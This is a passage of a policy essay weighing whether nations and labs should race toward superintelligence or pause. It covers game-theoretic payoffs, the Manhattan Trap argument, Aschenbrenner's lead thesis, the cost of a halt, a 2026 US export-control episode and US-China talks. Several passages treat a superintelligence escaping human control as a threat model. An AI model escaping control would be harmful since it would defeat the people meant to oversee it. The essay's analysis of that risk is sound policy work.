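Grace's point weakens the numerical case for joining the race more than one might expect. In the earlier example, a careful team raises the odds of a good result from 10% to 18% by joining, assuming its rivals are certain to build AI if it stays out. If there is instead some chance that they hold off, and that counts as a good result, at least for now, then staying out is better once that chance exceeds about 9%.

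The comparison with cloning is the weak part, because if one laboratory clones a baby, the rest of the world carries on as before, whereas a single superintelligence might end it. The precedents show that people can hold a technology back for decades, but not that they can stop it everywhere. Such a delay is still valuable if researchers use the time to work on safety.

### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, wrote about governments. They accepted the assumptions of those who want the United States to race, and argued that the same assumptions make racing a mistake:

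1. A race makes sense only if superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage, enough to defeat even a nuclear power, and if governments know this.
2. A rival that knows this will see an American project as a threat to its survival, and may attack the data centres while it still can. America avoids this only if the rival doesn't understand the stakes, can't detect the project or expects to win. But an ignorant rival isn't racing, a project that size is hard to hide, and a rival that expects to win is too close behind to leave any time for safety.
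3. If the rival can steal the work instead, the lead disappears.
4. An AI that could defeat any army would be a catastrophe if it escaped control, and the very rapid progress needed for such an advantage makes escape more likely.
5. If America keeps control, the few people in charge of the machine have the same advantage over their fellow citizens, which could end the democracy that the project was meant to defend.

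Katzke and Futerman concluded that countries are in a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each does better by racing, whatever the other does. Their example gives each country 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. On these figures, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that the other will too, so even quite poor inspections could be enough.

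But the figures are only an illustration. Suppose instead that racing alone is worth 8 and being left behind is worth −10, because it means subjugation. Both countries would still prefer mutual restraint, but each would need to be about 85% sure that the other would hold back before doing so itself. Governments want to race because they fear being left behind, so they are probably closer to this second case.

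### China and the cost of delay

The usual reply to all this is that if the democracies hold back, China will win. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The same year Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, turned the reply into an argument about safety. He argued that a country with a healthy lead can "cash in" part of it by using the extra months to make its AI safe, but a country in a close race won't have that time.

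Katzke and Futerman give an example that helps him. In it, America is about to finish a superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If America stops, there is a 20% chance that China builds one, and America regards Chinese dominance as no better than extinction. A government that thinks only of national survival should go ahead. Stopping may be better for humanity as a whole. If a Chinese system would also have a 10% chance of escaping control, the risk of human extinction is 10% if America builds and 2% if it stops. The reply is much stronger for people who think a Chinese victory would be about as bad as human extinction.

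Aschenbrenner's plan also requires that theft not erase the lead, that China not attack, that the American government use the lead to work on safety, and that the extra months be enough. If each condition has an independent 70% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all four is less than a quarter. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) especially doubted that the government would use the lead for safety, because the Trump administration had shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would have the right goals.

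They also doubted that China was racing. At least in public, it did not seem to talk or act as if it meant to reach superintelligence first, and Washington had loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China. But Alibaba's chief executive has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, as *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* notes, though a company's roadmap is not a national plan. The same paper describes a situation in which the leading country would prefer to pause, but the country behind would prefer to use the pause to overtake it. That is a good reason for America not to stop alone for long, but it isn't a reason to reject an agreement that binds both countries.

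Accelerationists object to any pause, whether or not China joins it. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in 2023 that slowing AI would lead to deaths, and called deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder. How many people would die because of a pause depends on how AI is likely to turn out. About 0.75% of the world's people die each year. If only people now alive count, and an AI that goes well would save all those still living, a twenty-year halt would mean losing about 14% of the people alive today.

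| Chance that AI goes well without a halt | Chance needed after twenty years to justify the halt |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5.8% |
| 70% | 81% |
| 90% | Impossible, since even certain success would not make up for the deaths |

Andreessen and Yudkowsky could agree on every line of this table and still disagree about the halt. A halt also needn't stop all medical AI, since Yudkowsky's *Time* article allowed a possible exception for systems trained only on biology.

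### Nineteen days in June

In 2000 Yudkowsky planned to move his project abroad if America banned it. The American government imposed something like such a ban on 12 June 2026, when it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Conner (2026) covers the episode in *The Many Open Questions*, and the Brennan Center (2026) described a chaotic ban on foreigners using one of the models, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic restored both on 1 July. In the meantime OpenAI had agreed, under pressure from the administration, to release GPT-5.6 at first only to a limited number of vetted organisations, and neither company moved abroad.

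So the US government can take a leading model off the market within days, without a new law, and the companies will obey. This is strong evidence that regulators have power over AI developers. Since the leading developers are American, the US government alone could probably hold back the most advanced AI for about as long as foreign competitors need to catch up.

A worldwide halt would take much more than the June order, which blocked the use of finished models but did not stop anyone from training new ones. The order was also not a good example of safety policy. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* described the resulting regime as "an arbitrary, post-hoc system without any rhyme or reason". The order shows that a government can stop a company, but it is no evidence that a government would do so for good reasons.

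Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also cannot be recalled. Khawam (2026) pointed out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish it. Controls then work only at certain chokepoints. The order also did not bind Chinese developers, and RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that American limits could let them win. Yudkowsky claimed in 2001 that relinquishment requires every party in the world to abstain, and one American company's obedience for nineteen days is little evidence against that.

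### Washington and Beijing

Katzke and Futerman thought that governments could check each other's compliance, because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that satellites can detect. They acknowledged that better algorithms or training spread over many sites could change this. Rendall and colleagues expected that people would eventually be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware. If so, a treaty that relies only on counting chips would gradually stop working, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares wanted to restrict research as well. The treaty would still delay superintelligence, and its signatories would need to decide how to use the delay.

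A halt has some public support. In October 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public wants it. In a poll, 64% of Americans agreed that nobody should develop it until those conditions are met, or at least until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Company leaders were divided. Rendall and colleagues note that in August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, was stressing "actions that accelerate American innovation". By September, however, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly favoured slowing down.

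That month Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. They also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that they agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence. Neither a dialogue nor an incident channel limits what either country may build, and experts quoted after the summit saw no breakthrough on AI.

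The closest precedent is the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. They signed a partial ban on nuclear tests within two months, but took until 1972 to agree on limits to their missiles. If Yudkowsky is right about how quickly AI will become dangerous, the United States and China have less than nine years to agree on limits to AI.
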